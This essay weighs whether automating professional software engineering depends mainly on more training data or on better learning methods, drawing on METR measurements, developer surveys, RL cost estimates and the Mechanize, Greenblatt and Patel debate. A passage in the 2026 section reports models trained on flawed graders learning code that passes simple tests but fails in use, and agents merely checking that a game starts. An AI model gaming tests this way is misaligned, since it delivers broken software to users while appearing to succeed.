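# Is automating professional software engineering mainly a data problem or an algorithms problem?

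## What the dispute is about and how coding agents are trained

Software engineering is the work of deciding what a program should do, building it, and keeping it useful as needs change. Coding agents now do a growing share of the building. These are language models, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, that read a code repository, edit files and run commands over many steps to finish a task. At some companies, agents write most of the code, but people still set the scope of the work, judge whether a design is sound, and talk to customers and colleagues. The dispute is about what would enable agents to do this work too. One camp expects more and better training data to be enough, while the other thinks today's learning methods are too weak for any affordable amount of data to be enough.

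In November 2026 agents were strongest at work that a program can check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete at a set success rate, usually half, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. On METR's original tasks the time horizon doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, added longer and more open-ended tasks, including designing new evaluations for METR's own use. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, Newsroom America reports, though the newest models were rated "borderline above the bar", compared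 with "clearly below the bar" for those of a year earlier. OpenAI also reported weaker results on tasks set by its employees than on METR's original tasks.

The size of the gap is disputed. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons far exceed what agents manage on real work inside OpenAI and Google, and that the gap is growing. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR's report of 5 November estimated that AI development at Anthropic was moving roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. That estimate is based on scores in well-specified tests, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so it is weak evidence about open-ended work.

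### What engineers do besides writing code

Engineers spend a small part of their week writing new code. In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked 484 developers at Microsoft in mid-2024 how many hours they had spent on each of sixteen activities over their last five working days. Communication and meetings took about 12% of the week, coding new features 11%, debugging 9%, designing systems 6% and reviewing other people's code 5%. The rest went to activities such as security rules, customer support tickets, documentation and mentoring. The developers wanted to spend about 20% of their time coding and 15% designing systems. The figures are self-reported and come from one company, only 8% of the developers invited took part, and a security drive at Microsoft may have made those weeks unusual.

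Other counts differ mainly because they define coding differently. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites two industry surveys with a figure of 16%, and another study with a figure above 60% that counts debugging, refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and similar work as coding. Agents also change how engineers spend their time. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 80% of engineers at one point and 82% at another said they spent less time writing code than before. Reviewing code was the only activity on which they reported spending more time, and the increase was modest.

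A survey from August and September 2026 shows where developers now draw the line. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, asked 171 users of coding agents who should do each of 19 tasks. Six of them give the pattern (shares in percent):

| Task | Wholly or mainly the human | Both about equally | Wholly or mainly the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
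| Final judgement that a change is ready to ship | 86 | 8 | 6 |
| Deciding what a task must achieve to be acceptable | 83 | 9 | 8 |
| Defining what counts as evidence that it works | 73 | 16 | 11 |
| Reviewing a change for gaps and risks | 36 | 28 | 36 |
| Implementing and checking with tests | 15 | 19 | 66 |
| Building throwaway prototypes | 4 | 12 | 84 |

The sample came from personal networks and LinkedIn groups, leans heavily towards Germany, and does not represent any wider population. The question was also about who *should* do the work. The same respondents overwhelmingly hold developers accountable for an agent's mistakes, and someone who will be blamed has reason to keep the final decision even if the agent judges well. The table therefore does not measure what agents can do, but it does show that the division of work is changing. Ververs and colleagues also studied four early adopters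 in 2025, who decided for themselves which information mattered for a task and how to split the work into reviewable pieces. By 2026 the typical user shared both decisions with the agent.

### Judgement, taste and communication in one decision

Suppose an engineer at a company that sells software subscriptions asks an agent to record which plan each customer has. The agent adds a column called "plan" to the table of customers, and all the tests pass. The database schema, which is the layout of tables and columns for storing data, now allows each customer only one plan at a time. Two years later the sales team signs a hospital group that wants a different plan for each department. By then the invoicing program and a dozen reports read that column. The company has to convert millions of records while the service is running, and it cannot recover customers' earlier plans because each change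 overwrote the previous one.

An experienced engineer might have hesitated on the first day and, if asked why, said only that customers always end up with two of everything. This is tacit judgement, because she foresees trouble from many past cases but could not write down the rule she is applying. Taste is the ability to rank designs that all work. Here, an engineer with taste would prefer a plain separate table of subscriptions to an elaborate scheme for every imaginable contract. Communication is needed too, because judgement and taste don't settle the matter. Somebody has to ask the sales team whether customers with two subscriptions are likely, and tell them how much delay the more flexible design will cause.

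In this example the agent lacks both skill and information. inside-it.ch's *Dirigenten gesucht*, a Swiss trade-press article that relays the view of Amazon Web Services, describes a request for something "fast". An agent that was not in the budget meeting cannot know whether the word means response time, early delivery or a low price, and where a specification is unclear it decides for itself. No general training set contains the minutes of that meeting, so the agent has to get such facts on the job.

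The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the best-known account of tacit knowledge in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). He argued that we can know more than we can tell. For example, a person can pick out a friend's face from a crowd of thousands but can't list the features that decided it. Polanyi thought that such knowledge passes between people mainly through practice alongside someone who already has it. His argument is a reason to doubt that engineering judgement can be extracted from manuals, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it can be learned from examples, since neural networks also recognise faces without being given a list of features.

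Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, argued more specifically in his essay "Programming as Theory Building" (1985) that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads. By this he meant their understanding of how the program relates to the world, why each part is the way it is, and how a new demand could fit in. He described a team that took over a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) with the full source text, thorough documentation and advice from its makers. The team proposed extensions that would have wrecked the compiler's structure, as the makers saw at once. Naur concluded that documents cannot replace the theory. If he was right, an agent that starts each session with no memory of a repository must rebuild the theory from text every time. But he was writing about human readers, and how well a model can do this needs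 to be tested by experiment.

### How training works

Developers of coding agents usually train them in three stages. In the first, pretraining, the model reads an enormous body of text, including public code, and predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) at each point. An optimiser then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. Repeated over trillions of tokens, this gives the model its knowledge of programming languages, libraries and common designs. However, public code is biased towards finished decisions, because a repository shows the schema its programmers chose but seldom the alternatives they rejected or the discussion behind the choice.

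The second stage is imitation. People record or write demonstrations of the work (opening a file, running a test, reading the error, making an edit), and the model trains on them with the same next-token objective. This teaches the model the general pattern of the work. It can also teach some knowledge that the demonstrators could not put into words, if that knowledge shows in what they do.

The next stage of training is reinforcement learning (RL). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) describes its general form, in which an agent observes its state, takes an action, receives a reward, and adjusts its policy (the probabilities with which it chooses actions) to collect more reward over time. Coding agents do this in an RL environment, a resettable software setting with a task and a grader. The grader turns an attempt into a reward,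 and may be a set of tests, a written rubric, another model or a person. When a program can compute the reward, practitioners call it a verifiable reward.

A common type of environment is built from code on GitHub, where many projects keep their code. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists its parts: a snapshot of a repository, a description of a problem, and hidden tests from the pull request (the proposed code change) that originally solved it. The agent sees the repository and the description. It receives a reward of 1 if its change makes the failing tests pass without breaking those that already passed, and 0 otherwise.

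One complete attempt is a rollout. A widely used method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model make several rollouts of the same task and scores each against the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the steps of a rollout more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose that 2 of 8 attempts pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each pass therefore receives an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure receives (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only one attempt had passed, it would have received about +2.65, so a success affects the update more when it is rarer. If all 8 attempts fail or all 8 pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

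Such empty groups are common. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model three times on the same 512 tasks, with 10,240 rollouts in each run. Of the 3,840 groups of eight, 2,365 had mixed rewards, so the model learned nothing from the other 38%. This is also why imitation comes before RL, because RL has nothing to reinforce if the model never succeeds.

Suppose that, for the subscription company's schema, four of eight rollouts put the plan in a single column, four build a separate table, and all eight pass the tests. They all get the same reward, so their advantages are zero, and this kind of training does not favour the design that would have served the company better two years later. To change that, somebody has to build a grader that scores the two designs differently, either by simulating later demands on the program or by predicting how much work those demands would take.

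### Sample efficiency, transfer and learning on the job

Sample efficiency is a measure of how few examples or attempts a learner needs to acquire a skill, and RL tends to do poorly on it. Wang and colleagues note that methods that learn purely from trial and error can need a very large number of samples, and in software engineering people often have to select and verify those samples by hand. GRPO in its usual form also reduces a rollout of several hundred commands to a single number, which it applies equally to the command that solved the problem and the ones that wasted time.

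Transfer means improvement on kinds of task that were not in the training set. If practice in repairing web servers also makes a model better at designing databases, a modest collection of environments could cover much of software engineering. With little transfer, developers must build environments for each kind of work separately. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, distinguishes how well a trained model transfers from how widely its learning algorithm can be applied. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the algorithm that trained it can master Go if it starts again on that game. A learning method can therefore work on almost any task even if the models it produces transfer poorly, as long as developers supply new data for each task.

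A model can also adapt without any change to its weights. In in-context learning, it adapts to what it has read during a session, such as a project's naming rules or a reply from the sales team. Forethought considers this far more sample-efficient than training from scratch, though still weak in important ways. The adaptation is lost when the session ends unless somebody saves notes for the next one. With continual learning, a deployed model would make lasting improvements from experience, as an engineer does who treats every schema differently after one painful database conversion.

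### The two positions in a form that can be tested

The question's wording comes from *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay from Mechanize, a start-up that builds RL environments. Nearly any agent failure can be blamed on either missing data or a weak learning method, so to make the question testable we can hold the method fixed. Suppose pretraining, imitation and RL stay as they are now, and a company buys all the data it can afford, including new environments and graders. If the problem is mainly data, the resulting agents would take over scope, design and dealings with customers as well as the code. If it is mainly algorithms, progress on the work other than code would stall before the money ran out, or the agents would repeat old mistakes whenever the work changed.

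Much here depends on what counts as affordable. The total cost of the data is roughly the number of skills that need their own data, times the number of examples each requires, times the price of an example. With invented figures, 500 kinds of judgement at 10,000 graded cases each and $200 a case would cost $1 billion, which the largest AI companies could afford. If skills transferred so well that data on 50 of these kinds was enough for all 500, the cost would fall to $100 million. But if each case is a design decision that can be graded only after two years of use, $200 is far too low, and spending more would not shorten the wait. A learning method that needed 100 cases instead of 10,000 would ease the problems of both cost and delay.

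The kind of data shortage also matters. Forethought, crediting the researcher Herbie Bradley, distinguishes between shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. A shortage of quantity requires more of what developers already have, such as more bug-fixing tasks of the same difficulty. A shortage of quality requires better examples of the same skills, through expert solutions, harder environments or the removal of bad material. A shortage of coverage means that the data does not show a skill at all. For example, existing software data might contain only the finished program, with no record of how the team reached its design.

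The two camps can agree about the quantity and quality of training data and still disagree about how much of an engineer's work it needs to cover. Code is abundant, but records of engineers weighing a design or questioning a customer are scarce. Forethought discusses a related case, automating AI research. It warns that if skills learned through RL continue to transfer poorly, developers may have to construct data for most parts of a large and varied workflow, by recording people's screens or building environments for each part. If those skills transferred well, developers would need to fill only a few of the gaps.

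Many people hold mixed views. Forethought thinks that shortages of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, but expects that automated researchers would then find learning methods that need no more examples than a person does. Someone else might think that debugging is a data problem, but that acquiring firm-specific knowledge requires continual learning. A person could also believe that today's methods would automate software engineering with enough data, but that a better method will arrive first because it would be cheaper.

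## The argument that better data and environments will be enough

Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published their case for the data view on 30 May 2025, six weeks after they announced Mechanize. All three came from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. Mechanize sells RL environments to AI developers, so its founders profit if developers believe the argument. In August 2026 Google was negotiating a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff, according to Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026), which cites Business Insider. Besiroglu joined Google DeepMind that month, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). This commercial interest is a reason to check the founders'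 figures and to give extra weight to the points they concede.

### The argument step by step

Erdil and colleagues begin by asking why models beat most engineers on narrow coding tasks, yet agents still need close supervision. Developers have already given these models more data and computing power than a person gets in a lifetime, so Erdil and colleagues accept that today's learning algorithms must be much less efficient than the human brain. Sceptics take this inefficiency as a sign that the whole approach will fail.

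The founders disagree because of the "bitter lesson" that the computer scientist Richard Sutton described in a 2019 essay. He argued that general methods that exploit more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in researchers' knowledge of a problem. Erdil and colleagues infer that large-scale training will find better ways of learning than people can design. Their example is in-context learning, which emerged from pretraining although nobody designed it. But people had to invent the methods that used the extra computing power, including the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Building thousands of environments by hand also looks rather like the manual transfer of human knowledge that Sutton warned against.

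They then ask the reader to imagine training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, on all the text available in 1980. Even with enough computing power, there would be far too little text. They think software engineering was in the same position in 2025, because the internet held enough data to teach models language but not enough to make them reliable agents. The example shows that a learning method can be good enough and still fail for lack of data. But children in 1980 learned to read and write from a tiny fraction of that text, so the example also shows how valuable a better method would be. This comparison favours the data view only if developers can afford the missing data.

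The founders would train models in the usual order, first by imitating professionals at work to get some early successes, and then with RL in realistic environments. They admit that skills learned through RL currently transfer poorly, but call this "essentially a data problem, not an algorithms problem". A model that practises on a few kinds of task can score well with habits that suit only those tasks. If the tasks vary enough, no narrow set of habits works on all of them, so training should favour more general skills.

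In the last step, they expect enough varied practice to enable models to learn from their own successes and failures on the job, without a custom environment or grader. RL could plausibly teach part of this. Suppose an environment contains ten tasks at the same simulated company. An agent that uses what it learned in the first task will do better in the tenth, so training reinforces that behaviour. But the agent also needs somewhere to keep what it has learned after the session ends, and the essay describes no mechanism for that.

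### What is hard to grade, and why full automation may come late

The founders considered the environments of May 2025 rudimentary. They compared training in them to learning software engineering without internet access or virtual machines, and without ever working with more than two people at once. Environments have since improved. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* describes some that combine Slack, a browser and a code editor, and that can interrupt the model halfway through a task with a request for a different feature.

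Grading is a harder problem. Erdil and colleagues concede that running tests is far easier than judging whether an agent has served a customer who cannot specify what they want, whether its code will be easy to maintain, or whether it has avoided decisions that are costly to undo. The subscription company's single "plan" column was one such decision. They write that without graders that can judge these things, nobody can know whether an agent could act as an independent engineer.

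The founders also think full automation may come surprisingly late. Compilers already generate nearly all machine code, and web developers now need only a few lines for what took pages of code in 2000, yet the number of software engineers has grown. They define full automation as the point when technology companies need nobody with software expertise. That would require a system that can handle almost any responsibility a person can at a computer, so they expect AI to take over a large share of other white-collar jobs first. In April 2025 Erdil and Besiroglu had timelines of 2045 or later, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*. Someone can therefore hold the data view and still expect full automation to take decades.

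### Where the data would come from

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that RL is at the stage language models were at before GPT-3, and that training across thousands of varied environments would bring a similar change. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, developers usually pretrained a model on general text and then tuned it separately for each task. GPT-3 was much larger and could do many tasks after seeing a few examples.

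To estimate how much practice this would take, the founders start with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, those problems would take a person about six years of continuous work. The model's RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. RL training that matched the pretraining budgets of leading models would use about 6 × 10²⁶, a thousand times as many, and so would need about 6,000 years of tasks. The founders give 10,000 years as the likely order of magnitude, roughly the human effort behind Windows Server 2008. The estimate assumes that developers keep the same number of attempts per task and passes through the data, and the founders admit they have little evidence on either.

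Writing that many tasks by hand would be impractical, so the founders propose "replication training". A developer gives the model a detailed specification of an existing program and rewards it for building one that behaves identically. The model's version can be checked against the original, and there are plenty of programs on the internet to use. Such tasks would reward careful reading, recovery from earlier mistakes and persistence over work that would take a person a month. They concede that good tests still take substantial effort to write, and that engineers rarely need to copy software exactly.

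A bigger limitation is that the specification already settles what to build. An agent that rebuilt the subscription company's program would get full marks for reproducing the limit of one plan per customer. Replication can therefore give an agent a lot of practice in implementing programs but very little in deciding what a program should do. Barnett and colleagues themselves doubt that it would be the last step to full automation, and suggest that it could be a bridge to another kind of training.

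Supporters of this argument look to experts to teach models judgement. In *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) call the tacit knowledge of specialists the bottleneck to further progress. They argue that low-paid contractors could label images, but teaching a model to run a company's servers takes full-time engineers who spend months on the training environments. The tasks must check whether a system keeps working when one part fails or demand grows, which simple tests do not do.

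This partly answers Polanyi, because an expert can put judgement into a task without stating it as a rule. The engineer who expects customers to end up with two of everything could build an exercise in which the sales team signs the hospital group halfway through. The grader would then measure how much of the program the agent has to rewrite. The answer is only partial because she still has to think of a case, like the hospital group, that tests her hunch.

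To show how much data matters, Besiroglu and colleagues point out that AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system, used more computing power than GPT-3 but could only play Go. They attribute the difference in abilities mainly to training data. However, AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, while GPT-3 learned by predicting text, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the data from the effect of the training method.

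### How much a task is worth spending on

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate the cost of the computing power used on each training task. In their experience, one attempt at a leading developer's task produced about 100,000 tokens in August 2025. They expected this to reach 500,000 tokens by August 2026, because Epoch AI had found that the length of such outputs was growing about fivefold a year. At $15 per million tokens, the public price of xAI's model Grok 4, one attempt would cost $7.50. DeepSeek-R1's training used 64 attempts per task, which would cost $480. If developers used each task five times across research and production runs, the total would be $2,400.

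The founders argue that computing power and data are complements, meaning each is worth more when the other is plentiful. On this view, it makes little sense to pay only $100 for a task that consumes $2,400 of computing power. They predicted that within about a year developers would favour quality over quantity and pay a few thousand dollars per task.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a much lower estimate in his 2025 post *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*. He put the cost at $0.10 to $1 per attempt, with 100 to 1,000 attempts per task. The founders' 64 × 5 = 320 attempts fall within his range, so the main disagreement is about the cost of one attempt. The table applies 320 attempts to both estimates and shows how much engineering time the same money would buy at $100 an hour, a rate Greenblatt uses.

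| Estimate | Cost per attempt | Computing cost per task | Engineering time for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, tasks of August 2025 | $1.50 | $480 | about 5 hours |
| Erdil and colleagues, forecast for a year later | $7.50 | $2,400 | 24 hours |
| Greenblatt, high | $1.00 | $320 | about 3 hours |
| Greenblatt, low | $0.10 | $32 | about 20 minutes |

When a commenter asked about the gap, Greenblatt said his figures were lower because developers also train on many smaller tasks and because public prices can easily be three times what a developer pays for the computing power. He agreed that the gap narrows considerably for the hardest software tasks. He also expected developers to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on the computing power for RL, because they can buy more chips faster than they can find good tasks. At his prices, that would be only $3 to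 $32 for an average task, though he thought some would cost far more.

Mechanize's tasks are expensive to make. *What working at Mechanize is like*, a page for job applicants, describes one engineer spending roughly a week on each task, mostly on building a reliable grader. At $100 an hour, a 40-hour week costs $4,000, which is more than even the founders' figure of $2,400. By their rule of thumb, such a task is worth making only if attempts at it are unusually long or several buyers share the cost.

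The rule is also crude, because the computing power a task uses doesn't measure what the model learns from it. If careful checking prevents one task in five from being useless, it saves an average of $480 in computing power per task at the founders' prices, but only $6 to $64 at Greenblatt's. At his prices, expensive tasks are justified only if the model learns things from them that it doesn't learn from cheap ones.

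By mid-2026, Mechanize's staff were describing a market that did not fit the prediction well. In the recorded discussion *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, Niederman, Yang and Erdil explained that RL needs so many tasks that developers want cheap ones in very large quantities. Developers pay more per task for evaluations, the tests their researchers use to compare versions of a model. Erdil used the comparison with cheap tyres again, this time to explain why evaluations are worth the money. He said a typical RL run uses each task perhaps a couple of times.

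### Whether the comparison with pretraining holds

Pretraining could grow quickly because people had already written varied text for other purposes. Someone has to build each RL environment or write a program that generates them, and an environment contains only the variety its builders put into it.

Mechanize's figure of ten thousand years is about 88 million hours, or 2.2 million tasks if the average task would take a person 40 hours. If each task took an engineer a week to build, building them all would take some 44,000 engineer-years and cost about $9 billion. Mechanize has a staff of around 35, and Greenblatt thought a leading company might reasonably spend $1 billion on environments. The total would be lower if tasks took far longer to solve than to build, as in replication training, but those tasks involve the fewest decisions about what to build.

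A model also learns less per token from RL than from pretraining. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that pretraining teaches a model something at every token, whereas RL on tasks that a machine can check may take thousands or even millions of tokens to produce one pass or fail. A pass or fail after 500,000 tokens carries at most one bit of information. RL with the same computing budget as pretraining would therefore teach the model less, which weakens the founders' comparison with GPT-3.

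Generating tasks automatically could change these calculations. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a researcher's post, notes that benchmarks for agents typically contain a few dozen to a few hundred hand-written tasks, far too few for RL, and that nobody can write thousands more by hand for every field. Mechanize already automates part of its own process. But Erdil doubts that models can yet make good tasks on their own, because they misjudge what is difficult or fair and give hints to the model being trained.

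He considers simulated customers a particular weakness. Hundreds of copies of a model told to try out an app tend to do the same few things, whereas a real user might paste an entire document into a password box. Human testers would supply that variety but cost too much to include in an environment. The comparison with pretraining therefore holds best for implementation, where existing software supplies both the tasks and the answers, and is much weaker for understanding customers.

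### Whether better environments would bring a sudden improvement

In a September 2025 post, Greenblatt disputed a view he had heard from others, that poor environments had held RL back and good ones would soon make progress much faster than the existing trend. He replied that the trend already reflected improvements in environments. Companies had been acquiring better ones through late 2024 and 2025, and he thought these accounted for a substantial part of the progress in that period. He argued that a steady trend is the sum of many advances that each look dramatic to the people working on them. He counted perhaps two clear breaks from trend in about twenty years, large-scale deep learning and possibly generative pretraining.

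This counts against a "GPT-3 moment", but much less against the data view as a whole. Greenblatt himself expected better environments to matter a lot over the following year or two. If automating software engineering is mainly a data problem, agents could improve steadily for years as environments improve.

Greenblatt also considered the possibility that companies had neglected environments until recently, in which case shifting effort to them could produce a jump. He answered that the effort would come from other projects that were probably almost as useful. Agents might also become able to build environments themselves. Greenblatt expected this help to grow gradually, and guessed that agents would first need to complete 24-hour tasks with 80% reliability, which he thought was perhaps three years away.

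One commenter doubted that companies would already have found the best use of their effort, since they have too few people and too few chances to test ideas. Another pointed out that OpenAI's rivals took about two years to match its early chat models, so companies might need until 2026 or 2027 to do RL well. Both objections are reasonable. The doubling time of about four months on METR's original tasks does not show whether the commenters or Greenblatt are right, because companies were changing their data, computing power and methods at the same time.

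### What Mechanize's staff said in 2026

The discussion between Niederman and colleagues contains a good new argument for the data view. Some hidden tests in early GitHub environments depended on details missing from the task description, such as the internal label of a form field. A model could pass such a test only by guessing what the test's author had chosen, and it received no reward for qualities that no test measured. Erdil thinks this trained models to write code that passes simple tests but fails in use. He gives the example of a pop-up window that closes and loses the user's text if the cursor slips outside it while the user is selecting a line. Models keep such habits even when users tell them to stop. If he is right, better tasks would remove the fault without any new learning method. This is a practitioner's interpretation, and confirming it would require comparing the same model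 trained on sound tasks and on broken ones.

One of Mechanize's own evaluations shows that easy grading is not enough. GBA Eval, released in May 2026 according to iFeng's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), gives an agent 24 hours to write a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. The console always produces the same pictures from the same inputs, and the agent can compare its work with a perfect reference. Yet Yang reports that no model plays the games to test its program. Most only check that a game starts, so their programs usually start games well and then go wrong during play. Practice on such tasks might teach agents to test a product by using it as a customer would, but Erdil finds that a related skill, anticipating which tests a grader will run, carries over poorly to other kinds of software.

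He also expressed more doubt about learning itself than appears in the May 2025 essay. He reasoned that a 30-year-old has lived about a billion seconds and so has read far fewer than a billion words, while a large model trains on something like 100 trillion. He called this inefficiency "a central problem" and said he did not know its cause.

Erdil described memory failures in agents that write notes for their next session and then repeat mistakes they had not recorded. He borrowed an objection from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in Mechanize, that nobody could learn the saxophone from a previous beginner's notes. He saw "fundamentally some issue with the way these models handle memory" and did not know how to resolve it. In 2025 the founders had expected richer RL to lead to learning on the job. Erdil now counts memory among the fundamental obstacles to replacing human workers,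 although he was speaking for himself and did not say that RL could never overcome it.

Judgement also remains hard to grade. An agent should ask its user about important decisions and leave trivial ones alone, but users disagree about which are which. Some are happy for an agent to change the main version of their code without permission, while others are furious, so a grader that satisfies one group trains the model to annoy the other. The people who build graders also learn of their mistakes late, through vague complaints after the model's release. Erdil says that developers often cannot build a good enough grader for taste and judgement, so they train on what they can measure. He still thinks the process works and cites the developers' growing revenue, though he acknowledges that revenue also depends on other things, such as how widely people have adopted the models.

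For learning on the job, he suggested starting with an evaluation. An agent would work for a long time in one setting with its own tools and history, and the evaluation would measure whether its later work there improved. The agent could store what it learned by any method.

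## The argument that learning methods must improve

Dwarkesh Patel, whose saxophone comparison Erdil borrowed, has argued since June 2025 that more training data will not be enough unless models also get better at learning. He is not an AI researcher, and he writes mostly about office work in general, with software engineering as one case. He is an investor in Mechanize and gains when AI developers buy environments, so his argument does not serve his financial interest.

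### What employees learn on the job

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) starts from the more than one hundred hours he spent building language model tools to tidy transcripts, find clips and help draft essays for his podcast. He rated the results five out of ten. His main complaint was that the models did not improve. His human editors got better over months by noticing what the audience liked and adjusting, and nobody had to build an RL environment for each part of their job. A model could often use his corrections for the rest of a session, but then lost them.

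He rejected the data view for office work as a whole, concluding that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, even if developers kept collecting data. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him he expected AI to automate office tasks within five years even without further progress, because data on those tasks was easy enough to collect.

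Patel thinks written summaries lose much of what a worker learns, but he makes a partial exception for software because so much of it is text. Even in software, he found that Claude Code would undo an optimisation he had worked out with it, because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change. Naur's compiler team failed similarly because it had the code but not the understanding behind it. A better summary would have kept the reason for the change, so Patel's example may show poor note-taking more than a limit on learning.

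Greenblatt agreed with much of the June essay, including the need for further AI progress, but in a comment on Patel's post he disputed the idea that RL can't resemble learning on the job. His best guess was that people learn mostly by noticing that something went well or badly, either from a colleague or from the result itself, and then adjusting. An RL update could work the same way. He thought AI systems were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each update, but he called these differences of degree and said, without giving figures, that both were shrinking.

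Even if agents differ from human engineers only in how many examples they need to learn, that difference can be enough to make better learning methods necessary. A sales manager will explain once or twice to a new engineer why some customers need two subscriptions, but if an agent needs a thousand such explanations, nobody will provide them.

Greenblatt also thought that other weaknesses were holding agents back more than the failure to learn on the job. In June 2025 agents could not match a person who had three hours for a software task, and he blamed their confusion and poor performance as agents. That objection has since weakened. With a doubling time of about four months, the time horizon on METR's original tasks would have grown more than tenfold by late 2026. As agents take on longer work, the failure to learn from it is more likely to be what limits them.

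In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the more practical objection that the hundred hours Patel had spent on such tools were nothing compared with the work that could go into them. Greenblatt similarly expected ordinary fine-tuning with a little RL to solve the podcast problems, and noted that nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use feature. Both replies are plausible for tasks that recur every week, but they apply less well to an engineer's work, where the next thing to learn may concern a different system.

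### How much data people and models need

Much of what workers know is useful in only one organisation. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel recalls a dinner where a biologist said her work had involved judging whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel objects that each laboratory prepares slides in its own way, so a custom training pipeline for this one small task would not be worth building, and the biologist would soon have a different task. At the subscription company, such local knowledge includes what the sales staff mean by "customer" and which old report the finance team still relies on.

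Because such knowledge comes in small amounts, models must be sample-efficient to learn it. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, at roughly 2,000 an hour. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, a difference he calls close to a million-fold. The ratio is 50,000 at 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 at 100 trillion, so his figure is towards the upper end of the range.

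The post *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real* objects that the comparison measures "the wrong loop". An agent starts a new job already pretrained, so what matters is how many more examples it needs. Patel partly answers this by saying that even after pretraining, each new skill takes at least hundreds of experts to write examples and grading rubrics, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. This comparison is more relevant to the dispute than the million-fold figure, but his evidence for it is mainly job advertisements from companies that sell training data.

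Larger models learn more from each token, so another possible answer is to make models much larger. Patel tests this with the scaling law from DeepMind's 2022 work on its Chinchilla model, which predicts a model's error, or loss, from its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

E, A and B are constants. When a developer splits its computing budget between N and D to minimize loss, the parameter term is 0.28/0.34 ≈ 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so the data term could be 1.82 times as large without increasing the loss. That would cut the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5, in line with Patel's figure of about ten. Size alone therefore cannot close a gap of thousands of times. However, the law describes next-token prediction during pretraining and does not directly describe how quickly a larger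 model learns within a session.

Patel accepts that inefficient training can still be worth the money. An AI developer trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so it can afford enormous amounts of data for any task that many customers share. In software engineering, the benefit depends on how much of the work is shared across customers. Patel thinks engineers deal daily with problems far from anything in the training data, and he would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. He gives no figures for how often such problems arise.

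### Skills built in before deployment

AI companies pay for environments that teach models to use a browser or build financial models in Excel. In the December essay, Patel argues that this fits badly with the belief that human-like AI is close. If models will soon learn on the job, there is little point in training them on each program in advance, and if they won't, they are not about to replace most workers. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compared buying experts' solutions to building the older "expert systems", for which companies paid specialists to put their reasoning into programs. Millidge took the effort involved as a sign that models still lack the core of human learning.

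One reply is that it costs less to teach a skill once during training than to teach it again for every customer. Patel agrees that this is true of common tools such as browsers and terminals, but thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company.

His argument also doesn't account for timing. A company that expected human-like learners in five years could still make money from spreadsheet skills until then, and one unsure of the date would have reason to prepare for both an early and a late arrival. The companies' spending is therefore only weak evidence of what their researchers expect, and even weaker evidence of what the methods can do.

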